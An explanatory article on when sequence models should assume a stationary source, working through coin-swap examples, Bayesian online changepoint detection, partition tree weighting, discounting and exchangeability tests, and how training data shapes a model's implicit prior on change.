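# When a sequence model should assume that the world is stationary

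## Fixed, trending and switching sources

A sequence model is a program that gives probabilities for the next item in a sequence, given the items so far. Language models do this for text, and forecasting models do it for sales, temperatures or prices. These forecasts depend on an assumption about the process that produces the items. The whole past is evidence about what comes next if that process stays the same, but after a change, the earlier items describe a process that no longer exists.

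Suppose ten coin flips come up HHHHHTTTTT. If one coin produced all ten, it seems to land heads about half the time, and the forecast for the next flip is about even. If somebody swapped the coin after the fifth flip, the five heads are irrelevant. The new coin has landed tails every time, so tails is the better bet (about 6 in 7, for a forecaster who started with no view of the new coin's bias). The forecaster can't tell from the flips alone which of these happened. A fair coin produces this exact record once in 1,024 tries, as often as it produces any other record of ten flips. Much therefore depends on how common coin swaps are, which the forecaster must learn from some other source.

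### One series, three forecasts

Numerical data leave room for more readings. Nau (2014), in *Review of basic statistics and the simplest forecasting model*, a set of teaching notes from Duke University, works through these twenty values:

- Periods 1 to 10: 114, 126, 123, 112, 68, 116, 50, 108, 163, 79
- Periods 11 to 20: 67, 98, 131, 83, 56, 109, 81, 61, 90, 92

If the values scatter around a constant level, the best forecast (the one with the smallest expected squared error) is their average, 96.35. If the level is falling steadily, the best forecast extends the fitted line, which drops by 1.739 per period. If the series is a random walk, in which each value is the previous value plus a random step that is equally likely to be up or down, the best forecast is the last value, 92.

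| Reading | Next value | Five periods ahead | Margin of error at longer range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant level | 96 | 96 | stays the same |
| Linear trend | 78 | 71 | widens slowly |
| Random walk | 92 | 92 | grows with the square root of the distance |

The readings also differ in how they weight old data. The average and the trend-line fit both give the first value as much weight as the twentieth. A random-walk forecast starts from the latest value each time one arrives (Nau, 2014, *Notes on the random walk model*), so earlier values no longer affect the point forecast.

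Nau drew the numbers at random from a population with a mean of 100 and a standard deviation of 30, so the constant-level reading is correct and the downward slope is an accident. This isn't obvious from the data, because the slope is 1.6 standard errors from zero, and a trendless series would show one at least that steep only about 12% of the time. The random walk is easier to rule out. Neighbouring values typically differ by about 41, so a walk of nineteen such steps would typically finish about 180 units from its starting point, but this series finished 22 away.

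Nau advises forecasters with no outside knowledge to assume no trend when the estimated trend is this weak. But each model's margin of error is calculated on the assumption that the model is correct, so it doesn't include the risk of having picked the wrong model.

### What a predictor does

The *source* is the process that generates the observations. For example, suppose a drawer holds a fair coin and a bent coin that lands heads nine times in ten. Somebody picks one without looking and flips it repeatedly. A predictor's *prior* is the probability it gives each possible source before it sees any data, here one half for each coin. Its first forecast for heads is therefore 0.70, the average of 0.5 and 0.9.

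Suppose the first flip comes up heads. The bent coin is more likely to land heads, so Bayes' rule raises the probability that it is the source from 0.5 to 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5), or 0.64. The probability of heads on the second flip is then 0.64 × 0.9 + 0.36 × 0.5, or 0.76. This forecast is the *posterior predictive*, an average over the possible sources, weighted by their probabilities given the data.

*Log loss* measures how good such forecasts are. It is minus the logarithm of the probability that the predictor gave to what actually happened. With base-2 logarithms the unit is the bit, so the loss is 1 bit for a probability of one half, 2 bits for one quarter, and 0 for certainty in the right outcome. *Regret* is the predictor's loss minus the loss of a predictor that knows the source. Suppose the coin is the bent one and the second flip is heads. The forecast of 0.76 has a loss of 0.40 bits.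 A predictor that knew the coin would have forecast 0.9, with a loss of 0.15 bits, so the regret is 0.25 bits. If the flip is tails, the predictor that knows the coin has the larger loss, so regret is informative only over many flips.

Next-item training uses the same score. Developers have the model forecast each item in a large set of sequences from the items before it, and adjust the model's weights (the numbers inside it that determine its output) to reduce the total log loss. A model trained on thousands of records from the two-coin drawer would score well by starting each new record at 0.70 and moving to 0.76 after a head, even without a description of the drawer. In *Exchangeable Sequence Models Quantify Uncertainty Over Latent Concepts*, Ye and Namkoong (2024) equate this kind of training with empirical Bayes, which fits the prior itself to data.

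Adaptation can continue after training, with the weights fixed. If a user puts a long list of flips in the input, most of them heads, a capable model raises its probability for heads. This is *in-context learning*. *In-Context Learning Dynamics with Random Binary Sequences* (2023) describes it with the formula for the posterior predictive,

p(y | x) = Σ p(y | h) p(h | x),

where x is the input, y is what comes next, and the sum runs over hypotheses h about what produced the input. The formula is a description of behaviour. Nothing in it requires the network to hold an explicit list of hypotheses, and whether a particular model fits it is a matter for experiment.

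### Does order matter, and does old evidence expire?

Flips are *independent* if earlier outcomes don't change the probabilities of later ones, as when the forecaster knows the coin's bias. Flips of the unseen coin from the drawer are not independent, since one head moved the forecast from 0.70 to 0.76, but their order still makes no difference. The record HHT has probability ½ × 0.5³ + ½ × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1, about 0.103, and so does THH. Observations are *exchangeable* when their joint probability is the same in any order. *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) notes that this is a weaker condition than independent draws from one distribution, as the drawer example shows.

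Exchangeability matters because of a theorem by the statistician Bruno de Finetti. As Ye and Namkoong state it, any infinitely exchangeable sequence has the same probabilities as one made in two stages, in which a source is drawn once from some prior and the observations are then drawn independently from that source. Exchangeability is thus the precise form of the assumption that every flip comes from one coin of unknown bias. Under this assumption, a forecaster who sees HHHHHTTTTT can ignore the order and keep only the counts, five heads and five tails. Words in ordinary text are not exchangeable, because their order matters, but Ye and Namkoong point out that whole units such as question-and-answer pairs may be exchangeable even when the tokens inside them are not.

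A source is *stationary* if the probability of any pattern does not depend on where in the sequence it starts, so a pattern is as likely at position 1 as at position 1,001. Every infinitely exchangeable sequence is stationary, because a shift in time is one way to rearrange the items. But some stationary sequences are not exchangeable.

A Markov chain is a source in which the next state depends only on the present one. Let the chain have two states, H and T, begin in either with equal probability, and repeat its present state with probability 0.9. At every position the probability of H is one half. At every position the pair HH has probability 0.45 and the pair HT has 0.05. The rule never changes, so the chain is stationary. Now compare two records with two heads and two tails each:

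- HHTT has probability 0.5 × 0.9 × 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.0405.
- HTHT has probability 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.0005.

The first is 81 times as likely as the second, so the chain is not exchangeable.

The ten flips, HHHHHTTTTT, could also have come from the chain. It then forecasts tails with probability 0.9, close to the forecast for a swapped coin, although the source has not changed. A forecaster that does not know the 0.9 has to estimate it from the nine transitions in the record, eight of which are repeats. A repeat at the start is as good evidence for this estimate as a repeat at the end.

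Deciding whether a model should assume a stationary world means asking both whether order matters and whether old evidence goes out of date. For a single unseen coin, the answer to both questions is no. For the sticky chain, order matters a great deal, but old evidence stays relevant. If the coin is swapped, the early flips tell us nothing about the current coin, and order matters because it separates them from the later flips. Sensitivity to order is therefore not enough to show that a model assumes that the source changes.

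In a *trending* source, the average level keeps drifting in one direction. A *regime-switching* source moves between stretches with fixed statistics, called regimes, and a *change point* is the moment when one regime gives way to the next. A random walk has no true trend, but it wanders because its steps add up. Forecasting any of these sources still requires finding something about it that stays constant. Duke University's *Stationarity and differencing* describes the usual methods, which are to subtract a fitted trend line from the series or to replace the values with the changes from one period to the next. A random walk's steps are stationary even though its levels are not. Whether old data remain useful therefore depends on what is being estimated. Once the latest level is known, earlier levels don't help predict the next one, but earlier steps are still good evidence of how large steps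 tend to be.

A source that switches between regimes can still be stationary. Suppose someone swaps coins at random, with the same small chance before every flip, and has always done so. This source can meet the definition because an observer who arrives at any time faces the same probabilities. But evidence about the current coin still goes out of date, and for a forecaster this matters more in practice than whether the source is formally stationary.

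### Why fixed weights make the question acute

A human forecaster who sees sales collapse can fit a new model, but a sequence model with fixed weights can adapt only through its input while it runs. Training has already determined how readily its forecasts move when the data seem to change. *In-Context Reinforcement Learning under Non-Stationarity* (Run and Ding, 2026) surveys this problem for models that choose actions and learn from rewards. Run and Ding observe that in an unchanging task, a longer history is usually more evidence about the same thing. After a change, the same history can mislead, but it can become useful again if the old regime returns, and a model that always preferred recent data would lose that benefit.

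Theoretical work on in-context learning has mostly assumed stationary tasks, which are the easier case. *Learning to Adapt* (Qin, Jiang and Zhu, 2026) and *In-Context Learning Under Regime Change* (Dudley, Bi and colleagues, 2026) both describe the field in similar terms.

### Two ways to be wrong

A forecaster can mistake chance variation for a real change, or miss a change that is real. Extending Nau's accidental trend makes the first error, giving a forecast of 78 for a series whose true mean is 100. Random walks often lead to the same error. Duke University's *Random walk model* warns that simulated walks often show trends that look significant, and gives the dollar–euro exchange rate as a real example. Over 4,006 daily observations, the rate had many peaks and valleys, but its average daily change was only a tenth of a standard error from zero.

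Nau's *Principles and risks of forecasting* illustrates the second error with American housing. Construction starts on single-family homes followed a fairly steady trend and seasonal pattern from 1991 to 2005. A standard model fitted to those years tracked the first five months of 2006 well, but then starts collapsed. Records back to 1959 showed several earlier downturns after similar sudden rises, so a forecaster who used them would have had more warning. Simply giving recent data more weight was therefore not the remedy.

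Massey and Wu (2005), in *Detecting Regime Shifts*, call the two errors over-reaction and under-reaction, and illustrate them with examples from business. Xerox over-reacted in the late 1980s when it moved resources to an X-ray method of making computer chips, expecting an industry-wide shift that did not come. A decade earlier, the bicycle maker Schwinn under-reacted when it took the mountain bike for a fad. Massey and Wu acknowledge that such stories are easy to tell in hindsight, and they turned to a controlled task in which the correct answer can be computed. The experiment draws balls from an urn with 60% red balls until it switches permanently to one with 60% blue balls. If the chance of a switch before each draw is 2% and the first ball is blue, Bayes' rule raises the probability that a switch has happened to only 3%. If each urn were 90% one colour instead, the same blue ball would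 raise it to 16%.

The people in these experiments adjusted too little to such differences. They over-reacted most when signals were noisy and switches rare, and under-reacted most when signals were precise and switches common. *Regime shift detection and neurocomputational substrates for under and overreactions to change* (Wang, Wu and Wu, 2026) also reports both errors, in volunteers who did a similar task in a brain scanner.

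Guarding against a change in the source makes predictions less accurate while the source is fixed. Dudley and colleagues trained small models on sequences in which the rule linking inputs to outputs changed once. Before the change, models that weren't given its exact time made larger errors than a model that was, because they were already hedging against a switch. They still made very large errors when the change came, and they needed several more observations to recover.

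## How an ideal predictor weighs a fixed source against a changing one

Hedging was right for the small models that Dudley and colleagues trained. When a source might switch, a predictor should give up some accuracy to guard against that, and probability theory determines how much. The ideal predictor starts with a list of possible sources, including some that change partway, assigns each a prior probability, and forecasts with the posterior predictive. If the prior matches how often each source really occurs, no other predictor has a lower expected log loss. *Memory-Based Meta-Learning on Non-Stationary Distributions* (Genewein, Delétang and colleagues, 2023) gives a short proof. Any other predictor's expected excess loss is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of the gap between two sets of probabilities that is never negative and is zero only when they agree.

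### One coin of unknown bias

For coin flips, de Finetti's theorem has a simple form. If an infinite sequence of flips is exchangeable, there is a prior π over biases θ such that every record with h heads and t tails has probability

P(record) = ∫ θ^h (1 − θ)^t π(θ) dθ.

Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024) use the theorem in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?* to argue that a model's forecasts for independent draws from one unknown source are Bayesian exactly when the model treats the draws as exchangeable. Exchangeability requires the martingale property, which means that the forecast for the next item equals the forecast for any later item given the same data.

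The sequence has to be one that could go on forever. Suppose a box holds one ticket marked H and one marked T, and somebody draws both. The orders HT and TH are equally likely, so the draws are exchangeable. But no mixture of coins behaves this way, because every mixture sometimes gives two heads or two tails.

The theorem leaves the prior open. If all biases are equally likely, the integral equals h! t!/(n + 1)!, where n = h + t. Dividing the probability of the record with one more head by the probability of the record itself gives the forecast for heads:

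(h + 1)/(n + 2).

The KT estimator, named after Krichevsky and Trofimov, uses the Beta(½, ½) prior, which puts more weight on biases near 0 and 1. After h heads in n flips, its forecast for another head is (h + ½)/(n + 1). After five straight heads, the uniform prior gives 0.86 for another head and the KT estimator gives 0.92. After five heads and five tails, in any order, both give 0.5.

Learning the bias of a fixed coin adds little to a predictor's total loss. For any sequence of n flips, the KT estimator's total log loss exceeds that of any fixed coin by at most ½ log₂ n + 1 bits, a bound cited in *Partition Tree Weighting* (Veness, White and colleagues, 2012). For 1,000 flips, that is about 6 bits.

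### Five heads, then five tails

With a uniform prior on its bias, a single coin produces the record HHHHHTTTTT with probability 5! × 5!/11!, or 1/2,772.

Suppose somebody swapped the coin exactly once, and the swap was equally likely to have happened in each of the nine gaps between flips. Both coins have unknown biases with uniform priors. If the swap happened in a given gap, the probability of the record is the probability of the flips before the gap times the probability of the flips after it.

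| Swap after flip | First part | Second part | Product | Forecast for heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/1,260 | 1/2,520 | 5/11 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/504 | 1/1,512 | 2/5 |
| 3 | 1/4 | 1/168 | 1/672 | 1/3 |
| 4 | 1/5 | 1/42 | 1/210 | 1/4 |
| 5 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/36 | 1/7 |
| 6 | 1/42 | 1/5 | 1/210 | 1/6 |
| 7 | 1/168 | 1/4 | 1/672 | 1/5 |
| 8 | 1/504 | 1/3 | 1/1,512 | 1/4 |
| 9 | 1/1,260 | 1/2 | 1/2,520 | 1/3 |

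The products add up to 0.0424. Dividing by nine gives the probability of the record under one swap, which is 0.00471, or about 1/212. The record is therefore 2,772/212, or about 13, times as likely under one swap as under none.

How far this should move the forecast depends on the prior probability of a swap. If the prior is 10%, the odds of a swap rise from 1:9 to 13:9, which is a probability of 59%. If the prior is 1%, the odds rise from 1:99 to only 13:99, or about 12%.

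If there was a swap, the forecast for heads is the average of the last column, weighted by the products, which is 0.177. If there was none, it is 0.5. The overall forecasts are:

- 10% prior: 0.59 × 0.177 + 0.41 × 0.5 = 0.31
- 1% prior: 0.12 × 0.177 + 0.88 × 0.5 = 0.46

Two ideal predictors with the same ten flips can therefore differ by 15 percentage points, and neither has made a mistake. (Both calculations assume no further swap before the eleventh flip.)

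All of the evidence for a swap comes from the order. The record HTHTHTHTHT has the same counts, and a single coin again gives it a probability of 1/2,772. But the same sum over the nine gaps is now slightly smaller, so the evidence favours a single coin by about 1.2 to 1.

### Allowing for any number of changes

Real sources may switch more than once, and a predictor has to update as the data arrive. Adams and MacKay (2007), in *Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection*, do this by tracking the *run length*, which is the number of observations since the last change. They also need a *hazard rate*, the probability that the current run ends at a given step. If changes are equally likely at every step and come once every λ steps on average, the hazard rate is 1/λ. For coin flips, the method works as follows:

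1. Begin with a run length of 0, with probability 1.
2. For each possible run length, forecast the next flip from the flips in that run alone, using (h + 1)/(n + 2). The overall forecast is the average of these, weighted by the probabilities of the run lengths.
3. When the flip arrives, multiply the probability of each run length by the probability that its forecast gave to the outcome.
4. Growth: move most of each result to the next longer run length, keeping back a fraction equal to the hazard rate.
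5. Reset: pool the fractions kept back at run length 0, which means that the next flip will come from a new coin.
6. Rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1, and return to step 2.

Suppose the hazard rate is 10% and the first flip is heads. Run length 1 then has probability 0.9 and run length 0 has probability 0.1, so the forecast for another head is 0.9 × 2/3 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.65. The probability that one coin produced both flips is 92% if the second is heads and 86% if it is tails. A surprising outcome moves probability towards shorter runs, so the predictor gives less weight to the older flips.

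Running the method on all ten flips with the same hazard rate gives a forecast of 0.23 for heads. There is a 50% probability that the coin used for the tenth flip was swapped in right after the fifth, and a 5% probability that one coin produced all ten flips. The forecast is lower than the 0.31 found above because a hazard rate of 10% per gap implies a 61% chance of at least one swap in nine gaps, whereas the earlier prior was 10% for the whole record, or about 1.2% per gap.

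Two regimes can have the same average and differ only in how much the data fluctuate. Adams and MacKay applied the method to daily returns of the Dow Jones index from 1972 to 1975. They fixed the mean at zero and let only the size of the fluctuations change. They set the average gap between changes at 250 trading days, or about a year.

Bayesian online change point detection requires a hazard rate chosen in advance. *Confirmatory Bayesian Online Change Point Detection* (2019) warns that the method's forecasts get worse when settings such as this one don't suit the data. The method also assumes that a new regime is unrelated to the old one. Dudley and colleagues describe a case where this is false because the rule linking inputs to outputs switches to roughly its own negative. The best predictor then keeps the old data and reverses the sign of what it learned from them.

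### Partition Tree Weighting

The number of possible run lengths grows with the record, so the full calculation takes longer at every step. Adams and MacKay suggest dropping run lengths whose probability is negligible. Veness and colleagues instead use a prior that restricts where changes can fall. As Genewein and colleagues describe it, the sequence has a change at its midpoint with probability one half. If it does, each half has a change at its own midpoint with probability one half, and so on down to single observations.

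This gives a short recursive formula. For a sequence x whose length is a power of two,

PTW(x) = ½ KT(x) + ½ PTW(first half) × PTW(second half),

where KT(x) is the probability that the KT estimator gives to the whole stretch and, for a single flip, PTW is the same as KT. Take HHTT. The KT estimator gives the four flips together a probability of 0.0234. For each half, HH or TT, the formula gives ½ × 0.375 + ½ × 0.25 = 0.3125. The total is therefore ½ × 0.0234 + ½ × 0.3125², or 0.0605. The first term is 19% of that, so the probability of a single coin has fallen from 50% to 19% in four flips.

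There are five ways to divide a sequence of four flips. Keeping it as one segment has a prior of ½, and each of the other four divisions has a prior of ⅛. The number of divisions grows extremely fast (458,330 for 32 flips), but the recursion sums over all of them, and its computation per flip grows only with the logarithm of the sequence length.

Switches in awkward places add more to the predictor's loss. In a sequence of 16 flips, the method can mark a switch after the fifth flip only by also cutting after the fourth, sixth and eighth. The simplest division that does this has a prior probability of 1/128, and the predictor has to relearn the coin's bias after each needless cut. An older method by Willems averages over every possible division and has no favoured positions, but its running time grows with the square of the sequence length.

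### The discount rule

Many practical systems use a simpler method. They keep a count of heads and a count of tails, multiply both by a discount factor γ (gamma) at each step, and add 1 to the count for the new outcome. A flip from k steps ago has weight γ^k. The weights add up to 1/(1 − γ), so γ = 0.9 gives a memory of about 10 observations and γ = 0.98 a memory of about 50. Researchers have also fitted discount factors to language models' forecasts to measure how much weight the models give to old flips.

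O'Neill, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Adaptive Context Tree Weighting*, proposed a discounted KT estimator because the ordinary one barely moves once it has seen many samples. A sliding window of recent flips would also solve the problem, but the program would have to store the window, whereas discounting needs only two numbers. (Their γ is the fraction removed at each step, or one minus the γ used here.)

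For HHHHHTTTTT with γ = 0.9, the final counts are 2.42 heads and 4.10 tails. Adding 1 to each for the uniform prior gives a forecast of 0.40 for heads. With γ = 0.7, the forecast is 0.28.

The discount rule can come close to the Bayesian forecast on any one record, but it reduces the weight of old flips at the same rate whether or not the new ones agree with them. In the run-length method, old flips keep most of their weight until there is evidence of a change, and then they can lose it within a few flips.

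### What each error costs

The price of needless discounting is a forecast that never settles. If a coin has a fixed bias p, the discounted estimate is a weighted average of independent flips. Once the record is long, its variance stays at

p(1 − p)(1 − γ)/(1 + γ).

This is the variance of a plain average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) flips, which is 19 flips for γ = 0.9 and 99 for γ = 0.98. More data don't reduce this variance.

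The opposite error is adapting too slowly. Suppose a coin lands heads 75% of the time for 50 flips and 25% of the time afterwards. A plain running average is about 0.75 when the bias changes, and it takes about 50 more flips to fall to 0.5 (37.5 + 12.5 expected heads in 100 flips). If the change came after 5,000 flips, the same fall would take about 5,000 more. With a discount factor γ, the delay depends on γ and hardly at all on the length of the history.

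| Discount factor | Typical error on a fair coin | Extra log loss per flip on a fixed coin | Flips to move halfway after a switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.115 | 0.038 bits | 7 |
| 0.98 | 0.050 | 0.007 bits | 34 |
| 1 (plain average) | shrinks towards 0 | shrinks towards 0 | as many as came before |

Log loss measures both errors in bits. Over 10,000 flips of one fixed coin, discounting with γ = 0.98 has a regret of about 73 bits, and the KT estimator has a regret of at most 7.6. If the bias instead switches from 0.75 to 0.25 after 5,000 flips, the KT estimator ends up near 0.5, and its regret is about 1,890 bits. The discounted estimate has a regret of about 92 bits, of which the switch accounts for only 19. If these were the only two possibilities, discounting would have the lower expected loss whenever the chance of the switch was above roughly 3.5%.

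Averaging over possible changes guards against change with a much smaller loss than discounting. Veness and colleagues show that their method loses at most one bit in total to the KT estimator on a record with no change, because it puts half of its prior on that case. Its total loss on 10,000 flips of a fixed coin, including the KT estimator's own loss, is therefore at most 8.6 bits. (A predictor that doesn't know the length in advance loses up to about 8 bits more.) This is a one-off loss, while the loss from discounting accumulates for as long as the coin stays the same.

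When the source does change, the guarantees are looser. In *On Probability Estimation by Exponential Smoothing*, Mattern (2015) studied a close relative of the discount rule that smooths the forecast probabilities directly. He showed that, with the best fixed rate, this method's excess loss on n flips in s segments is at most about s × 3.7√n bits. The bound for Partition Tree Weighting grows with s × (log n)². For 10,000 flips and one switch (two segments), the bounds are about 740 and 216 bits. These are worst cases, and typical losses are lower. But in simulations by Veness and colleagues, averaged over 50 runs, Partition Tree Weighting also did noticeably better than discounted counts when there were few switches.

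Compression of real files shows the same trade-off, since better predictions of the next bit make a smaller file. O'Neill and colleagues tested discounting on the 18 files of a standard collection. It improved compression for four files and made it slightly worse for the other fourteen. When they joined the files end to end, so that the statistics changed at each boundary, discounting improved compression by nearly 1.3%.

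### Trends and random walks

The same reasoning extends to numerical series. Suppose each value is a hidden level plus random noise of variance r, and the level itself takes random steps of variance q. If both are normally distributed, the ideal forecast settles down to a discounted average of past values, with

(1 − γ)²/γ = q/r.

Engineers call this the steady state of the Kalman filter. If the level never moves, γ is 1 and the forecast is the plain average, while if there is no noise, γ is 0 and the forecast is the last value. The constant-level and random-walk forecasts for Nau's twenty numbers, 96 and 92, are the two extremes of this rule. When the steps are a tenth as large as the noise, γ is 0.90 and the memory is about 10 values.

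A trend requires a different kind of evidence, and the weight a given slope deserves depends on how the series varies around it. If the values scatter independently around a straight line with a typical error of σ, the estimated slope has a standard error of about σ√(12/n³). If the series is a random walk with drift, with steps of typical size s, the standard error of the drift is s/√n, which shrinks far more slowly. If the true slope were 1.739 per period, the size of the accidental one in Nau's data, and the noise around the line were 30, the slope would be two standard errors from zero after about 25 periods. In a random walk with steps of 41, that would take about 2,250 periods.

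When a random walk has no drift, even the best forecast h periods ahead has an average squared error of hs², where s is the standard deviation of a single step. Estimating a drift from n past steps and extending it raises this error to hs²(1 + h/n). With 19 past steps, the increase is 26% at five periods and 100% at nineteen. If the walk does have a drift μ, leaving it out adds (hμ)² to hs². Extending the estimated drift therefore reduces the average error only if the true drift is larger in magnitude than s/√n, the standard error of the estimate. This threshold is the same at every forecast distance.

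Nau's twenty values favour a constant level over a pure random walk, but they don't settle whether there is a trend. A constant level makes the values about 1,000 times as probable as a pure random walk does, with both models at their best-fitting settings. Correcting for the constant level's extra fitted parameter reduces this ratio to about 230, which is still strong evidence. The evidence on the trend depends almost entirely on the prior for its slope. If slopes are typically about 2 per period in either direction, the data favour a trend by 1.2 to 1. If they are typically about 5, the data favour no trend by 1.5 to 1. The data also can't rule out a slow random walk beneath the noise. A level with steps of 2 would typically wander only 9 units in twenty periods, too little to notice against noise of 30, but 63 units in a thousand.

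### Why the data alone cannot settle the choice

A model that allows enough switches can fit any finite record perfectly. If each flip has its own coin, which always lands the way that flip landed, the record has probability 1. The best single coin gives HHHHHTTTTT a probability of only 1/1,024. The perfect fit has no value for forecasting, and an ideal predictor avoids it by averaging over the biases that the coins might have had, an average that depends on the prior.

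In the extreme case, no amount of data could distinguish a changing source from a fixed one. Suppose somebody draws a new coin before every flip, with all biases equally likely. Each flip then comes up heads with probability one half, whatever came before. A single fair coin, never swapped, behaves the same way, so any given sequence of flips has the same probability under both sources.

These two sources at least lead to the same forecasts. The sticky chain, which tends to repeat its last outcome and whose rule never changes, is a more troublesome rival explanation for the ten flips. If all values of its repeat probability are equally likely, the chain gives HHHHHTTTTT a probability of 1/180, slightly more than the 1/212 for a single swap. The probability of heads on the next flip is 0.18 under the chain and 0.177 under the swap. Five flips ahead, it is still 0.177 under the swap but 0.39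 under the chain, which may well have switched back to heads by then. The ten flips hardly distinguish these explanations, so the longer forecast depends on which was more plausible beforehand.

Statistical tests are designed to limit false alarms without using a prior. Five heads and five tails can appear in 252 orders, all equally likely if the flips are exchangeable. Only two of these separate the heads completely from the tails, so an analyst who had planned to look for this pattern would reject exchangeability with a p-value of 0.8%. Yet with a 1% prior, the probability of a swap was only 12%. The p-value is small because a single coin rarely produces such a record, but if swaps are rare, most such records still come from single coins.

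A predictor that checks for a change after every flip has a harder problem, because it has many chances to raise a false alarm. *Testing randomness* (Vovk, 2019) reviews a solution based on betting. A gambler starts with 1 unit of money and bets against the hypothesis that nothing has changed, at odds that would be fair if it were true. If nothing has changed, the chance of ever reaching 20 units is at most 1 in 20, so a large fortune is evidence against the hypothesis whenever the gambler stops.

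Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2021) proved in *Testing exchangeability* that the simplest form of this approach fails for coin flips. At every step, the bet must be fair, or worse than fair, for every possible bias. The gambler can't gain on heads, because one possible coin always lands heads, or on tails, because another always lands tails. The gambler's fortune can therefore never grow. Ramdas and colleagues connect this to the more general fact that a source that may choose a new coin at each step, depending on the flips so far, can reproduce any probability law on binary sequences. A bet that is fair or worse at each step for every fixed coin is also fair or worse for every switching pattern, so it can't detect any of them.

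Two methods avoid this problem. Ramdas and colleagues judge the whole record instead of each step, dividing its probability under some alternative by its probability under the best single coin in hindsight. For the ten flips and the one-swap alternative, that ratio is 0.00471 × 1,024, or 4.8, well short of the 20 that keeps false alarms below 5%. Vovk develops the other method, in which the gambler sees only how unusual each observation is compared with those so far, with ties broken at random. Fair bets on these rankings can win money when the source changes.

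Both approaches detect large changes easily when they have enough data. In *Conformal testing in a binary model situation*, Vovk (2021) simulated 5,000 flips with a 10% chance of a 1, followed by 5,000 with a 40% chance. A gambler who knew neither bias nor the time of the change turned 1 unit into about 10^195. Winnings grew more slowly as the second stretch went on, because the new flips joined the data against which later flips were compared. A test may therefore fail to signal a change that happened long ago because most of its data came after the change.

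Ramdas and colleagues also ran a test for Markov chains on the same simulation. They had not designed the test to detect change points, but it gave overwhelming evidence against a single coin. Over the whole record, a 1 follows another 1 about 34% of the time and follows a 0 only 22% of the time, because most of the 1s come from the second stretch. Rejecting exchangeability therefore doesn't show whether the source tends to repeat itself or has changed.

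No test can detect every departure from exchangeability. If only the first flip came from a different coin, all the evidence is in that flip, and more flips of the second coin won't help. Tests become reliable when the analyst narrows the kinds of departure they need to detect. *Theoretical guarantees for change localization using conformal p-values* (2025) gives a test whose probability of detecting a lasting change of distribution approaches one as the record grows. If the analyst stops collecting data when a test raises an alarm, the length of the record depends on the data, so standard methods for locating the change, which assume a fixed length, are no longer valid. *Distribution-free changepoint localization after sequential change detection* (2026) addresses this problem.

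*A complete characterization of sequential testability and change detectability in i.i.d. models* (Ramdas, 2026) gives the exact conditions for testing and change detection when observations are independent. A test is guaranteed to succeed eventually only if there is a countable list of finite patterns such that each new source makes at least one of them more probable than any old source does. If the old coin could have had any bias, no such list exists, because the new coin is one of the possible old coins. Detecting the change then requires observations from before it, as in Vovk's simulation.

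When a change can be detected, the delay in detecting it grows with the logarithm of the time allowed between false alarms. If a coin's known bias changes from 0.1 to 0.4, the delay is about 30 flips when one false alarm is allowed every 10,000 flips, and about 44 when one is allowed every million.

All of these methods look for changes that have already happened. Predicting whether the next flip will come from a new coin is a separate problem, and past flips help with it only if switches follow some stable pattern. Suppose a forecaster who can see every switch has watched 1,000 gaps between flips without one. If the forecaster treats the gaps as exchangeable and puts a uniform prior on the hazard rate, the chance of a switch in the next gap is 1/1,002. But this calculation assumes that the hazard rate has not changed.

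## How training gives a model its expectation of change

In the examples so far, the forecaster chose the hazard rate or the prior on swaps. Nobody chooses either for a sequence model. Its expectation of change comes from training, in which its developers choose the data and adjust the weights to reduce log loss.

### The lowest expected loss

Suppose the training sequences come from several sources. Source i produces a share wᵢ of them and gives a sequence x the probability Pᵢ(x). A sequence picked at random from the training data is then x with probability

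M(x) = Σ wᵢ Pᵢ(x).

This is a Bayesian mixture whose prior is the set of shares. Let Q be any other predictor. Its expected excess loss over M, for sequences drawn from the training data, is

Σ M(x) log [M(x)/Q(x)],

which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the previous section. To see why it can't be negative, use the fact that the natural logarithm of z is never more than z − 1. The average of log [Q(x)/M(x)] is therefore at most Σ Q(x) − 1, which is zero or less because probabilities add up to at most 1. Reversing the sign gives the result.

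*Learning Source Structure* (Feder and Urbanke, 2026) breaks the excess loss down by position in the sequence. At each position, the excess is the average divergence between the model's forecast and the mixture's forecast, which is the posterior predictive. A model therefore can't lower its average loss at any position by departing from the posterior predictive.

Suppose a model is trained on a million records of coin flips. In 90% of them, one coin produces every flip, and in the other 10%, the coin is swapped once somewhere in the first ten flips. Each coin's probability of heads is drawn uniformly from 0 to 1. About 325 of the single-coin records and 471 of the swapped ones begin HHHHHTTTTT. The next flip is heads in about 246 of these 796 records, so the forecast with the lowest log loss is 31%, the same as Bayes' rule gave for a 10% prior on a swap. If only 1% of the records contained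 a swap, the forecast would be 46%. The share of training records with a swap therefore acts as an implicit prior on switching.

*Next-token pretraining implies in-context learning* (Riechers, Bigelow and colleagues, 2025) stresses that a model's loss on one pattern therefore depends on everything else in its training data. In the example, training on swapped records slightly worsens the model's forecasts for fixed coins, adding at most log₂(1/0.9), or about 0.15 bits, of loss per record. A model trained only on fixed coins avoids that loss, but its training doesn't teach it to discard old flips after a swap. Feder and Urbanke found that small networks trained on unchanging sources adapted slowly when the source changed.

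Training can push a model only weakly toward the right switching rate. If 10% of records contained a swap but the model behaved as if 1% did, its loss would be higher by at most 0.21 bits per record on average, however long the records were. That difference matters over a million records, but in a large and varied training set many other improvements would reduce the loss by more.

Researchers can estimate a model's learned prior by having it generate sequences from an empty prompt. *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* (2026) applies this method to a network trained on flips of coins with uniformly distributed biases, and the biases of the generated sequences roughly follow that distribution. For a model trained on switching sources, the same method could estimate how often the model expects a switch.

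### One concept per document

The idea that language models learn from a prompt in this way goes back to *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021). The survey *The Mystery of In-Context Learning* (2023) credits Xie, Liang and colleagues with the first Bayesian interpretation of in-context learning.

In their model of text, each document has a hidden *concept*, drawn once from a prior. The concept sets the rules of a hidden Markov model, which moves between unseen states and emits a token from each. In short biographies, for example, the states might run from name to nationality to occupation. To predict the next token well, a language model has to infer the concept from the text so far.

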